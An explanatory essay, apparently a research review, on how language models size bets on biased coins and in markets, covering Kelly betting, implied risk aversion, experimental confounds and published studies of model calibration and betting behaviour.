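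In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes a more general version of this test for language models, based on a theorem by the economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito. The model divides a budget between claims that pay out in different events, at prices that change from one problem to the next. The theorem gives the exact condition under which one set of beliefs and one risk-neutral or risk-averse utility function can explain all the choices. Andrews found no published test of this kind on a language model. He also stresses that passing the test shows only that some beliefs and some utility function fit the choices, and that both could be terrible.

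The experimenter can also ask the model how likely heads is. But Andrews cites work in which models' reported probabilities didn't fully explain their choices, so a model may not base its stake on the probability it reports. Stating the odds in the prompt helps only if the player accepts them, and some of Haghani and Dewey's players did not.

Changing the stated odds provides another check, because a stable γ should predict how the stakes change with the odds. A player who maximizes expected log wealth stakes 10% of it on a 55% coin and 40% on a 70% coin. A player who stakes 20% on both has an implied γ of 0.5 on the weaker coin and 2.1 on the stronger one, so no single γ explains both stakes.

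Atanasov and colleagues found something close to this in people who bet repeatedly on a coin whose stated odds changed. A Kelly bettor raises the stake by one percentage point of the bankroll for each extra point of edge. The 103 players without advice raised it by about a quarter of a point. Another 109 players saw a suggested Kelly stake before each bet, such as 9 cents from a balance of 23 cents on a 70% coin, but still raised their stakes by only about two-thirds of a point. People often treat stated probabilities as less extreme than they are, which explains part of the shortfall, but less than half by the researchers' estimate. An experimenter who tested these players on only one coin would have calculated a precise γ that mispredicted their bets at other odds.

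### Confounds with language models

The $25 game and its answer are published. *The Kelly Criterion and Utility Function Optimisation for Stochastic Binary Games* (Miller, 2025) is one of many papers that derive the Kelly fraction 2p − 1 for a biased coin, and Whelan notes that the internet is full of Kelly calculators. A model that stakes exactly $5 may therefore be repeating an answer from its training text. A memorised answer no longer works if the odds change. For instance, a coin that wins 57% of the time and pays 1.3 to one has a Kelly fraction of about 24%.

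A model can still apply a memorised formula to new numbers, so the experimenter also needs to disguise the problem. The prompt might describe a farmer who decides each year how much grain to sow, knowing that a good year doubles the sown grain and a bad year destroys it. If the model stakes the Kelly fraction on coins but not on grain, it is probably recognising the coin problem. The disguise has to preserve what the bankroll is for, because a farmer who will starve without grain has good reason to sow a smaller share of it than a gambler would bet.

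The prompt may also supply the objective, for example "maximise your expected winnings" or "grow your bankroll over the long run". The stakes then mostly measure how well the model follows instructions. To find the model's default objective, the experimenter has to leave the objective out of the prompt. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) does this with portfolios instead of coins. In its illustrative problem, the chooser only has to state a preference between an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10% and an expected return of 12% with a standard deviation of 20%.

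A prompt that names no goal is most useful when compared with an otherwise identical prompt that names one. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) tested models on single 50/50 gambles, where nothing compounds. In some scenarios, such as one about agricultural policy, most of the instability in the models' choices came from adding a sentence that told them to maximise a particular quantity.

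Play money is a related problem, since a model may take more risks with a bankroll that is only a score. The experimenter can keep the numbers fixed and change the consequences the prompt attaches to them. Mikaelson and colleagues told models that their final tokens would determine, for example, how many extra processor cores they received, and most of the reliable changes were towards the safe option. The models never received any cores, so the result shows only how they respond to a described consequence.

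A habit of betting round numbers can also look like a risk preference. The Kelly stake on a $25 bankroll is $5, which a model that favors round numbers would also pick. On a bankroll of $37.40, the Kelly stake is $7.48, and a model that still bets $5 is staking only 13%. Rounding affects the implied γ most when stakes are small. Betting $2 of $25 on the 60% coin implies a γ of 2.5, while betting $3 implies 1.7. Varying the bankroll and the odds between games keeps the same round number from matching the same fraction every time.

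A model that can run code may simulate thousands of games before it bets. Its stake then depends on whether its program maximises the mean, the median or the chance of reaching some target. The experimenter should run the game with and without code, and keep the programs, since they show directly what the model chose to maximise. Without code, an arithmetic error can look like a preference. Changing the odds also helps tell the two apart, because an error is unlikely to produce the same γ on every coin.

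Finally, repeated runs of a model may be near copies of each other. A model picks each piece of text at random from weighted options, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely one. At a temperature near zero, every run gives almost the same answer. Higher temperatures don't always add much variety. Mikaelson and colleagues asked each question 50 times at a temperature of 1, and the answers barely varied for three of the four frontier models they tested.

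Fifty matching answers to one prompt are closer to one observation than to fifty. Andrews recommends giving the model the same formal problem in several wordings while keeping its assigned role fixed. Mikaelson and colleagues used 37 rewordings that preserved the information, such as "5 in 10 times" for "50%", and 31 that added a sentence that shouldn't matter, such as a warning that a financial adviser would review the answer. The order of the options needs to vary too, since Buchanan and Foster found that moving an option could change how much a model valued it. In a coin game, the experimenter can make tails the favoured side in half the games.

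The experiment also needs many random seeds for the coin, so that different games have different sequences of heads and tails. If every game has the same flips and the model always makes the same bets, the experimenter sees only one path of bankrolls. Different sequences take the model through long losing runs, large winnings and the same bankroll reached in different ways. In these situations, betting a constant fraction of the bankroll, betting a fixed amount and doubling after losses result in different stakes.

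## What models stake when they are told the odds

In *Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?*, Bell, Haghani and White (2026) asked Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to play Haghani's earlier coin-flip game. They report that every model answered very well and used the Kelly criterion to explain how it would bet.

In describing the coin test, Bell and colleagues leave out the prompts, the number of runs, the stakes and whether the models knew of a cap or a last flip. They also don't make clear whether the models played any flips or only described how they would play. An answer grounded in the Kelly criterion could mean, for example, staking $5 of the first $25, or working out the 20% and then halving it to be safe.

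Searches combining the names of current models with terms such as "Kelly", "biased coin" and "bet sizing" found no published record of how much a model bet on each flip of a coin with known odds in its favour.

### The same four models in the market

Bell and colleagues mention the coin game because the models did much worse in their main test, the Crystal Ball Challenge. In this test, a player sees the front page of the *Wall Street Journal* a day early, with any mention of market moves blacked out. For example, a player shown Wednesday's page, which covers Tuesday's events, trades at Monday's closing prices and exits at Tuesday's. The player can bet on a rise or a fall in the S&P 500 share index and in 30-year US government bonds, and can borrow to bet many times their wealth.

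The game uses fifteen trading days, one for each year from 2008 to 2022, all drawn from the more volatile half of days. In an earlier experiment, 120 finance-trained adults with $50 each broke even on average, and about a sixth of them lost it all.

The models started with $1 million of play money and went through the fifteen days ten times. They saw the text of each page but no market data. Bell and colleagues told them to play as a typical middle-aged, wealthy American investor. This investor had no financial wealth outside the bankroll, paid no taxes, and had a pension that covered subsistence needs.

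| Model | Average stock position | Average bond position | Daily volatility | Average final wealth | Sharpe ratio per day | Implied γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.8× | 7.8× | 33.3% | $2,594,258 | 0.31 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5 | 6.9× | 5.6× | 19.4% | $1,472,347 | 0.21 | 1.1 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 11.9× | 11.3× | 34.8% | $968,181 | 0.12 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.7× | 11.2× | 38.5% | $492,357 | 0.02 | 0.1 |

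A stock position of 10.8× means that the model bet $10.80 on the direction of the stock market for every dollar it had, so a 1% move the wrong way cost it 10.8% of its wealth. Volatility is the standard deviation of the model's daily returns. At Grok's average position, stocks moving about 8.4% against it would have wiped out its wealth, unless its bond bet offset some of the loss. Bell and colleagues point out that the US stock market has moved by more than 9% on seven days since 2000.

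### The Merton share

To judge how much risk was too much, Bell and colleagues use the Merton share, a rule for how much of one's wealth to put into a risky asset. Suppose an investor holds a position worth k times their wealth in an asset whose return, over and above what cash earns, averages μ with a standard deviation of σ. When the moves are small, the value of the position to the investor is roughly

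kμ − γk²σ²/2.

With γ = 1, this is essentially the approximation to the growth rate for a coin with a small edge. A larger γ increases the penalty for risk. Setting the derivative to zero gives the Merton share:

k = μ/(γσ²).

For the 60% coin, μ is the edge of 0.2 and σ² is 1 − 0.2², or 0.96. The Merton share is therefore 20.8% when γ is 1, close to the Kelly fraction of 20%, and 10.4% when γ is 2, close to the exact answer of 10.1%. *Efficient Multivariate Kelly Optimization Reveals Sigmoidal Scaling Laws* (2026) explains that the Merton rule approximates Kelly betting when the edge is small, but that the Kelly fraction levels off towards 100% as the edge grows. On a coin that wins 90% of the time, the Merton share for γ = 1 is 222% of the bankroll, while the Kelly fraction is 80%.

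Multiplying the Merton share by σ gives the amount of volatility that the investor should accept:

best volatility = (μ/σ)/γ.

The ratio μ/σ is the Sharpe ratio, a standard measure of return relative to risk. Bell and colleagues assume that a typical wealthy investor has a γ between 2 and 4. For such an investor, even a Sharpe ratio of 0.3 a day, about what Claude achieved, would justify a daily volatility of only 7.5% to 15% (0.3/4 to 0.3/2), while the four models had daily volatilities of 19% to 39%.

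Under the same rule, dividing a model's Sharpe ratio by its volatility gives the γ for which its positions would have been the right size (last column of the table). Bell and colleagues don't do this calculation, but it complicates their conclusion that none of the models connected the market problem with the coin problem. Claude and ChatGPT have a γ near 1, so they took about as much risk as a log-wealth investor who knew in advance how well the trades would go. That was too much risk for the investor they were supposed to imitate, but it was not overbetting in the Kelly sense.

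Gemini and Grok did overbet. Grok made 4.5% a day on average and still finished slightly behind. The compound return is roughly the average return minus half the variance. For Grok, that is 0.0446 − 0.348²/2, a loss of about 1.6% a day. Bell and colleagues calculate that if Grok had made every bet 60% smaller, it would have finished with $1.27 million. Its volatility would then have been about 14%, close to the Kelly level for its Sharpe ratio. Gemini barely had an edge and would have needed to cut its bets by 90% to finish just ahead, with $1.005 million.

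### What the market test can't settle

All of these judgments depend on the Sharpe ratios, and fifteen days are too few to measure them well. If the days are independent, Claude's ratio of 0.31 has a standard error of about 0.26. Playing the same days ten times adds little information, because the models tended to make similar bets each time. On the fourth day, for instance, Claude bet eight times its wealth against stocks in all ten runs.

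Without the third day, Claude's average final wealth would have been about half as large. Stocks fell by 3.5% that day and bonds rose by 2.7%. Claude had bet an average of 19 times its wealth against stocks and 14 times its wealth on bonds, so it roughly doubled its money.

When a coin's odds are stated, there is one correct bet size for each level of risk aversion, γ. A front page doesn't come with odds, so a large position may reflect either a taste for risk or too much confidence in the forecast. Claude's volatility of 33% would suit an investor with γ = 2 only if Claude expected a Sharpe ratio of about 0.67, which is roughly equivalent to calling an even-money coin correctly 78% of the time. Claude called the market's direction correctly 61% of the time.

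Bell and colleagues doubt that any reasonable expectation could justify the positions. They are probably right, although the pension in the instructions works like money outside the game and justifies somewhat larger stakes. But if the models were overconfident in their own forecasts, they made a mistake before deciding how much to bet. Bell and colleagues conclude that the models couldn't apply the Kelly criterion once the problem looked like a market instead of a coin flip. The comparison doesn't establish that, because the coin prompt supplied the odds and the market prompt did not.

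### Stronger models, and a book on bet sizing

Bell and colleagues repeated the market test with Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. All three had better Sharpe ratios than the standard versions, but only Claude became more careful. Its volatility fell from 33% to 19.5%, while ChatGPT's rose from 19% to 27% and Gemini's from 38.5% to 53%.

Despite better forecasts, Gemini lost 47% of its money over the fifteen days because it staked far too much on them. Its daily return averaged 8.3%, but the approximation for compound returns gives 0.083 − 0.533²/2, or about −6% a day, which would leave a typical player down 60% after fifteen days.

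The experimenters then told the models to "read" the experimenters' own book on investment sizing, *The Missing Billionaires*, before playing. Grok had no high-reasoning mode, so they used its standard model. The table shows each model's results without the book and then with it.

| Model | Average stock position | Daily volatility | Average final wealth | Implied γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.2× → 1.7× | 19.5% → 4.8% | $3.34m → $1.37m | 2.6 → 9.8 |
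| GPT-5, high reasoning | 6.1× → 1.1× | 27.0% → 4.1% | $2.76m → $1.20m | 1.3 → 7.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.6× → 3.3× | 53.3% → 9.9% | $0.53m → $1.30m | 0.3 → 2.2 |
| Grok, standard | 11.9× → 2.2× | 34.8% → 6.3% | $0.97m → $1.12m | 0.3 → 2.2 |

The share of correct calls changed by less than three percentage points for every model, so the book affected how much they bet, not how well they forecast. With the book, Gemini recovered and Grok moved into profit, but Claude and ChatGPT made much less money than before. Bell and colleagues accept that these two may have become too cautious.

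Volatility fell by 75% to 85% for every model, even though Claude's positions already suited an investor with γ between 2 and 4 and Gemini's were far too large. If each model had calculated its own Merton share, the cuts should have differed much more. The models seem to have treated the book as a general instruction to bet less.

Bell and colleagues run an investment firm, Elm Wealth, and the book they found helpful is their own. They report no comparison with another book or with a single sentence asking for smaller bets, and they don't say whether the models were given the text or recalled it from training. This leaves open what caused the fall in stakes, though the fall is so large that these gaps don't make it doubtful.

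### Treasure chests with stated odds

The closest thing to a record of coin-flip stakes comes from an adapted version of the Cambridge Gambling Task, a psychology test of how people bet when they know the odds. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave it to five models. A gold coin is hidden in one of ten treasure chests, which are of two types, for example six of one and four of the other. The player guesses which type of chest holds the coin and stakes 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 95% of their points at even money.

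Betting on the more common type is the same as betting on a biased coin that wins 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. The game has eight phases of eight bets each. The player starts each phase with 100 points, and the final score is the sum of the points from all eight phases. The prompt includes an instruction to maximise points in each phase and a statement that every round is independent. It also includes the results of earlier rounds and a request to give reasons before choosing.

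This table gives the best stakes for a player who looks only at the current phase. A player maximizing expected log wealth can't choose the exact Kelly fraction, so they have to take the best stake on the menu.

| Chance of winning | Kelly fraction | Best available stake for log-wealth | Best available stake for expected points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 25% | 95% |
| 70% | 40% | 50% | 95% |
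| 80% | 60% | 50% | 95% |
| 90% | 80% | 75% | 95% |

All five models picked the more common type almost every time. The 120 students who played the same game did so less often, especially when the split was six to four. Some of Haghani and Dewey's players made a similar mistake when they bet on tails.

The models differed widely in how much they staked. OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 staked around 90% of their points whatever the odds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed above 60%, GPT-4o generally staked less than 50%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro typically staked less than 30%, though noticeably more when the odds were best. The students staked about 25% at the weakest odds and considerably more as the odds improved. All five models date from 2024 or early 2025, so these results are weak evidence of how newer models would bet.

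The prompt asked for the most points, and a player who maximizes expected points stakes 95% at all four odds, which explains the flat stakes of o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) found a similar tendency towards rational choice among reasoning models in one-off gambles. The stakes of o4-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude are not evidence of a preference for risk itself, since a risk-neutral player would stake at least as much as any of them did, though Li and colleagues describe all three as strongly risk-seeking.

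The other models' flat stakes are harder to explain, because no constant γ fits them. A player who always stakes 50% has an implied γ of 0.37 when the chance of winning is 60% and 2.0 when it is 90%. For a player who always stakes 60%, the figures are 0.29 and 1.6. The students Atanasov and colleagues tested also adjusted their stakes too little to the odds, but most of these models seem to have adjusted even less.

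### What the reset does to the best stake

The points reset to 100 after every eight bets, so a player who loses nearly everything soon starts over. These results therefore don't show that o4-mini would stake 90% of its bankroll in a long coin-flip game.

If each phase has two bets at each of the four odds, a player who always stakes 95% finishes a phase with an average of 2,059 points but a median of only about 14. With the log-wealth stakes in the table, the average is 687 and the median is 484. The log-wealth player usually does better within a single phase.

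Over the whole game, however, the 95% player has both the higher average score and the higher median score. If all eight guesses in a phase are right, the 95% player earns about 20,900 points, more than the log-wealth player could earn by guessing correctly in all 64 rounds. The chance of a perfect phase is about 9%, so the chance of at least one in eight phases is 54%.

The reset gives each phase its own bankroll, so someone who cared about the typical final score could sensibly stake 95% here and 20% in a game of 300 flips with a 60% chance of winning and no reset. o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did well at this task, but their high scores are not evidence for or against Kelly betting when losses carry over.

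### Did the models misjudge the odds?

Li and colleagues also fitted a choice model to the results and concluded, on weak evidence, that language models overestimate the probability of likely events. A player who did so in the coin-flip game would overbet.

Their choice model gives the probability of picking red as

c r^α / (c r^α + (1 − c)(1 − r)^α),

where r is the share of red chests, c is a bias towards one colour and α measures how far the player distorts the odds. With no colour bias and α = 1, a player facing six red chests and four blue ones picks red 60% of the time. With α = 5, the highest value that Li and colleagues allowed, the figure is 88%.

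The formula uses the same number for the chance that the player picks red and for the player's belief that red will win. A player who knows that red has a 60% chance of winning should still pick red every time, because it is always the better bet, and doing so pushes α as high as it can go. GPT-4o and o4-mini both came out at about 4.98 or 4.99, almost at the limit. These values show that the models consistently chose the likelier type, but not that they believed 60% was really 88%.

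Asking the models for their estimates, or changing the payout while keeping the same chests, would have tested this more directly.

### Does the wording of the objective move the stake?

On an uncapped 60% coin, a model told to maximise its expected winnings should bet all $25 on the first flip, while one told to grow its bankroll as fast as possible over the long run should bet $5. A model given no objective has to choose one. The same searches found no experiment that compares these prompts on a favourable coin.

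Li and colleagues come closest, but they never changed the goal. They ran 19 variants of the chest game on GPT-4o, ten times each. Some changed the temperature, multiplied the points by five or ten, or added 100 or 200 points to the score. Others moved the bets to an economic or medical setting, or told the model to play as someone of a certain age, ethnicity or attitude to risk. In every variant, GPT-4o hardly changed its stakes when the odds changed.

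The flat pattern evidently did not depend on one particular prompt. The variants are weaker evidence about objectives, because telling a model to act like a cautious person is different from telling it to maximise long-run growth, which implies a definite stake at each set of odds. The researchers also did not repeat the variants on o4-mini or DeepSeek-R1. Those models' high stakes may well have been a response to the instruction to maximise points, and the obvious test would have been to drop that instruction.

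Other experiments with coins and similar bets leave the same gap. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), a model chooses between betting 25 and 75 on a coin and is told to maximise the expected value of the bet. The experiment tests whether the model learned the coin's bias from its training data, so the goal did not need to vary, and nothing carries over to a second bet. *AI as Decision-Maker* (2024) lets models choose how much to invest when they are equally likely to double the money or lose it. That bet has no edge, so a player maximising log wealth would stake nothing.

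Results from other gambles suggest that goals matter. Mikaelson and colleagues saw shifts when a prompt named a quantity to maximise. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025), asking a model to set its own profit target made it take more risk, though it was playing a slot machine rather than betting on a favourable coin.

The market test is another reason to expect explicit guidance to work better than a hint. Bell and colleagues described the investor's circumstances and left the models to work out how cautious such a person would be. The standard versions all took more risk than the experimenters thought suitable. After being told to read the book, every model cut its positions sharply. The book may have supplied a formula, a warning or both, so the result can't show which of these caused the change. A coin-flip version could test them separately by giving one group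 of models the Kelly formula, another a plain request for caution, and a third neither, all at the same stated odds.

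## When the model must estimate the odds

Suppose an even-money coin lands heads 55% of the time, but the player has to work that out. A log-wealth player who gets it right stakes 10% of the bankroll on heads, for a growth rate of

0.55 ln 1.1 + 0.45 ln 0.9 = 0.0050,

or about 0.5% per flip. A player with the same goal who believes the coin lands heads 65% of the time stakes 30%. The belief sets the stake, but the real coin decides the results, so the growth rate is

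0.55 ln 1.3 + 0.45 ln 0.7 = −0.0162.

This player expects the bankroll to grow by 4.6% per flip, but it shrinks by about 1.6%. The table shows what happens to a starting bankroll of $25 under other beliefs about the same coin.

| Believed chance of heads | Stake | Growth rate per flip | Median bankroll after 300 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0% | $25 |
| 52.5% | 5% | 0.38% | $77 |
| 55% (correct) | 10% | 0.50% | $112 |
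| 57.5% | 15% | 0.37% | $77 |
| 60% | 20% | −0.01% | $24 |
| 65% | 30% | −1.6% | $0.19 |

The player in the last row is overbetting with no taste for risk at all, though the stakes alone wouldn't show that.

A small error costs little, and the cost then rises quickly. If the coin wins with probability 0.5 + δ and the player's belief is off by ξ, the edge is 2δ and the stake is 2(δ + ξ). The earlier approximation for a small edge, edge × stake − stake²/2, then gives a growth rate of

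2(δ² − ξ²).

The player's bankroll therefore grows only if the error is smaller than the coin's distance from 50%. In *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions*, Aldous and Bruss (2023) find the same dependence on the squared error in several other betting problems, as long as the true probability isn't close to 0 or 1.

### Being closer to the truth than the price

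The coin is a special case of an identity that Grady and colleagues give in the background to their football-betting benchmark:

growth = D(p*‖q) − D(p*‖p).

Here p* stands for the true odds, q for the odds implied by the price, and p for the player's belief. An even-money price implies 50% for each side. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities describes outcomes that really follow another:

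D(p*‖q) = sum over outcomes of p* ln(p*/q).

It is zero when the two sets agree and positive otherwise. The first term in the identity is the growth available to someone who knows the true odds, and the second is the growth lost to the player's error. For the player who believes 65%, these terms are 0.0050 and 0.0212, and their difference is the −0.0162 calculated earlier.

The identity assumes that the price includes no bookmaker's margin and that the player spreads the whole bankroll over the outcomes in proportion to p. For the coin, the player bets 65% on heads and 35% on tails. The tails bet cancels an equal amount of the heads bet and leaves a net stake of 30% on heads, the usual Kelly stake.

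A player's estimate only has to be more accurate than the probability implied by the payout odds. Even-money odds imply 50%, which is far off for a 70% coin, so a player who overestimates that coin by ten points loses only about a third of the available growth. The same error on a 55% coin, where 50% is nearly right, makes the player lose money over time.

Picking winners isn't enough either. The players who believe heads has a 55% or 65% chance both bet on heads every time and win equally often, but the 55% player grows richer while the 65% player goes broke. They differ in calibration, which is how closely their probabilities match how often heads comes up.

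Language models have had trouble estimating odds. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested models on 300 questions from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Every model was overconfident. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 12 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5, the best of them, and 39.5 points for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning. GPT-5.2 was still about as accurate as the others. These models date from late 2025, and an average gap doesn't give the error on any one bet, but an error of 12 points would be more than enough to lose money on the 55% coin.

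*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) used several methods, including the Kelly criterion, to turn models' forecasts into bets. Kelly treats the whole gap between the forecast and the market price as a real edge. When a model misjudged the edge, the stake could be far too large, and a single big loss could empty the bankroll. Many models ended with a return of −100%.

### Staking less as a guard against error

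Random errors are a reason to stake less than the Kelly fraction even when they are as likely to be too low as too high. Suppose the coin's true edge is m, and the player's estimate of it is m plus an error that averages zero and has variance τ². The player stakes c times the estimated edge, so c = 1 is full Kelly. Put this stake into the small-edge approximation and average over the errors, and the growth rate is

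cm² − c²(m² + τ²)/2.

The errors cancel in the first term. They don't cancel in the second, because it depends on the square of the stake. The best choice of c is

c = m²/(m² + τ²).

If the typical error in the player's estimate is as large as the edge, the player should stake half of what the Kelly formula recommends. Staking the full amount gives the bankroll no growth on average. On the 55% coin, estimating the odds by counting heads in 100 flips gives an error of this size. After 25 flips the best stake is about a fifth of the Kelly recommendation, and after 400 it is about four-fifths.

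In *The Axiomatic Trader*, Li (2026) derives a limit of the same form for trading strategies. The safe fraction of the Kelly bet shrinks as the trader uses up more of the data's information in searching for a strategy, and is at most half once the search has used all that information.

It may seem that uncertainty by itself should make a log-wealth player stake less, but it doesn't. The growth rate is linear in the probability of winning, so only the player's average belief matters. Someone who is sure that a coin wins 60% of the time and someone who thinks it equally likely to be a 50% or a 70% coin should both stake 20%. The reason for caution is that a raw estimate is often a poor average belief. After three heads in three flips, the observed share of heads is 100%, and the Kelly stake would be everything. A player who started out thinking every bias equally likely should instead put the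 chance of heads at

(k + 1)/(n + 2)

after k heads in n flips. Here that gives 80%, for a stake of 60%. A player who expects most coins to be nearly fair should move even less.

A player can allow for error in the estimated odds by adjusting the probability or by cutting the stake. *Optimal Betting* (2025) describes earlier results in which a fractional Kelly strategy is equivalent to full Kelly on estimates already pulled towards a more cautious value. Successful gamblers have used both methods. According to Grady and colleagues, Bill Benter, who bet on horse races in Hong Kong, blended his model's probabilities with the public's, then staked only part of the Kelly amount to reduce his exposure to the remaining errors.

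In *Kelly betting on horse races with uncertainty in probability estimates*, Metel (2017) notes that half Kelly is popular among gamblers. The method with the highest returns in his paper accounts for uncertainty in the probability estimates when choosing bets, and it wagered much less than standard Kelly.

Half Kelly also protects against some consistent overconfidence. The player who mistakes the 55% coin for a 65% coin would stake 15% of the bankroll instead of 30%, and the bankroll would grow by 0.37% per flip instead of shrinking by 1.6%. Half Kelly isn't enough for a player who believes the chance is 80%, because that player would still stake 30% and the bankroll would still shrink.

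### How models learn a coin's bias

A model that sees a coin's past flips before betting has to estimate the probability of heads from them. Several experiments have tested this step, but none asked the models to bet.

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) tested small open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2. They measured the probability each model gave to "heads" and "tails" as the next word after each of 50 openings, such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", and found that every model started out favouring heads.

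The researchers then told the models how biased the coin was, for example that it landed heads 20% of the time. Base models, which have learned only to continue text, mostly ignored this and kept giving heads a probability of about 60% to 80%. Versions trained to follow instructions did slightly better, mainly when the stated chance of heads was 0% or 100%.

Example flips in the prompt worked better than statements about the coin's bias. Three flips noticeably improved the models' probabilities, but even 100 did not bring them all the way to the true bias. Model size made little difference in a separate family of models with up to 12 billion parameters.

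Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models update in a broadly Bayesian way from poor starting beliefs, but the match is loose. In one test, the coin landed heads 75% of the time for 50 flips and 25% of the time for the next 50. The models' probabilities fitted Bayesian updating best if each new flip reduced the weight of all the earlier ones. Each new flip multiplied that weight by 0.88 for the base version of Llama and by 0.47 for the instruction-trained version, which amounts to a memory of roughly eight flips and two flips. Mistral's instruction-trained version had the longest memory, about eleven flips.

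Forgetting old flips makes sense if the coin may change, as this one did, but it discards useful evidence if the bias is fixed. With the base Llama's factor of 0.88, estimates of a 55% coin's bias would keep varying by about 12 percentage points around the true value, no matter how many flips were observed. A player who staked full Kelly on those estimates would lose money.

Somewhat larger models err in both directions. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed seven open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, 100 flips of coins that landed heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. The models' estimates usually moved in the right direction. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, which would lead to underbetting, while larger ones often went too far towards 0% or 100%, which would lead to overbetting.

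A player who keeps betting must estimate the odds correctly and then revise that estimate by the right amount after new flips. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Same Answer, Different Future*, using nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. They gave each model either a full record of earlier flips or a summary of the counts, then added new flips and used the change in its estimate to calculate how many new flips the old evidence was worth. For an ideal observer, 64 old flips are worth 64 new ones in either form. In the models' estimates, they counted as 20 to 53 new flips when given as a full record and 9 to 151 when given as a summary. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

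These differences change the next bet. Suppose a coin lands heads 36 times in 64 flips, then 4 times in the next 16. An ideal observer who started with no opinion about the coin would now put the chance of heads at exactly 50% and stop betting. A player who treats the 64 old flips as if they were 20 would bet about 15% of its bankroll on tails, while one who treats them as 151 would still bet about 6% on heads.

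The wording of the question also mattered. The largest model, Qwen3.5-397B, treated a summary of 64 flips as worth 9 flips when asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses, but as worth 25 when asked for the probability of heads on the next toss.

Li, Wu and colleagues also help explain why Gupta and colleagues found that models ignored a stated bias. In Llama 3.1 8B, a stated probability hardly affected the next outcome the model predicted, but it did affect the model's answer to a direct question about the coin. A record of flips affected the prediction but hardly affected the answer. A model may therefore work out a sound stake from a stated 55% even if its next-word probabilities don't match that figure.

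Most of the problem disappeared when the models could reason before answering. Three of the open models then wrote down the old counts, added the new flips and answered from the total. They treated 64 flips as worth between 58 and 67, whether the flips appeared as a summary or a record. When a model miscounted, its answer followed the wrong count. Among newer proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 treated 64 flips as worth close to 64 in both forms, though Claude's reasoning could not be switched off. GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 55% to 73% of the weight it gave a record.

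A current model that keeps a written tally should therefore be able to estimate a coin's bias well enough to size its bets. Prediction markets are harder because the model has no counts to add up and has to judge how strong its evidence is.

### Stakes as a sign of confidence

If a model's beliefs drive its stakes, an experimenter can try to infer its confidence from its bets. Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, tested this in a pilot study that used 100 maths and logic questions instead of coin flips. Six models answered the questions, and three others (Grok 4, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max) predicted whether each answer was right. They made their predictions in four rounds of 25 questions and received the results after the first three rounds.

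Each predictor played three runs in which it only answered yes or no and three in which it also bet on every prediction. In the betting runs, it started with a million units of a play currency called LLMCoin and staked between 1 and 100,000 coins on each prediction at even money. Its total stakes in a round could not exceed its bankroll, and its goal, set in the prompt, was to finish with as many coins as possible. Across all predictors, each kind of run produced 5,400 predictions.

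| Stake in coins | Number of bets | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| Over 40,000 | 170 | 98.8% |

Predictions backed by larger bets were more accurate, and only two of the 170 largest bets lost. Todasco concludes that bets show how confident a model is, which yes-or-no answers don't.

The table probably overstates the effect, because it measures bets in coins rather than as shares of the bankroll. The average bankroll grew from 1 million coins in the first round to 4.3 million at the start of the last, so splitting it evenly over a round's 150 bets would have meant about 6,700 coins per bet in the first round and about 29,000 in the last. Accuracy rose from 75% to 87% over the same rounds. Some of the large bets were therefore more accurate because they came later, but this is unlikely to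 explain the near-perfect record of the largest bets.

The final bankrolls provide another check on how well the models sized their bets. The average run finished with 6.7 million coins, compared with about 7.0 million if the models had made the same predictions but divided their whole bankroll evenly over every bet. Qwen beat the even spread in all three of its runs, which fits Todasco's description of it as the most Kelly-like bettor. Grok fell short of it in all three, and Mistral in two of three. The shortfall could come from coins the models held back as well as from large bets on wrong predictions.

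The betting format had less effect on the predictions. Accuracy was 81.5% with stakes and 79.1% without, but with nine runs in each condition, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.089). Accuracy rose more between the first and last rounds in the runs with betting (12.0 points) than in those without (2.9 points), but the betting runs also started four points lower.

The models weren't asked for probabilities in the runs without stakes, so the pilot shows that stakes carry more information than a bare yes or no, but not whether they carry more than a stated percentage. A small stake is also hard to turn into a probability. Predictions backed by 1,000 coins or less were right 74% of the time, and a log-wealth player offered one such bet alone would stake 48% of the bankroll on it. The models staked so little because they needed the same coins for 149 other bets, so their stakes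 rank the predictions but don't give the odds.

### When bets and stated probabilities disagree

A model's bets can also imply a probability that the model would never state. The undated blog post *Heuristics when LLMs play a betting game* describes a small test with a fair 1,024-sided die. Bet A pays 50 if the roll is a prime number, and Bet B pays some other amount if it isn't. Each model was told to maximise its expected winnings and answer with one letter and no reasoning.

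By changing the payout on Bet B, the author looked for the point at which each model switched from one bet to the other. If p is the chance of a prime and b is the payout on Bet B, the two bets are equally good when 50p = b(1 − p), so a switch at b implies a belief of

p = b/(50 + b).

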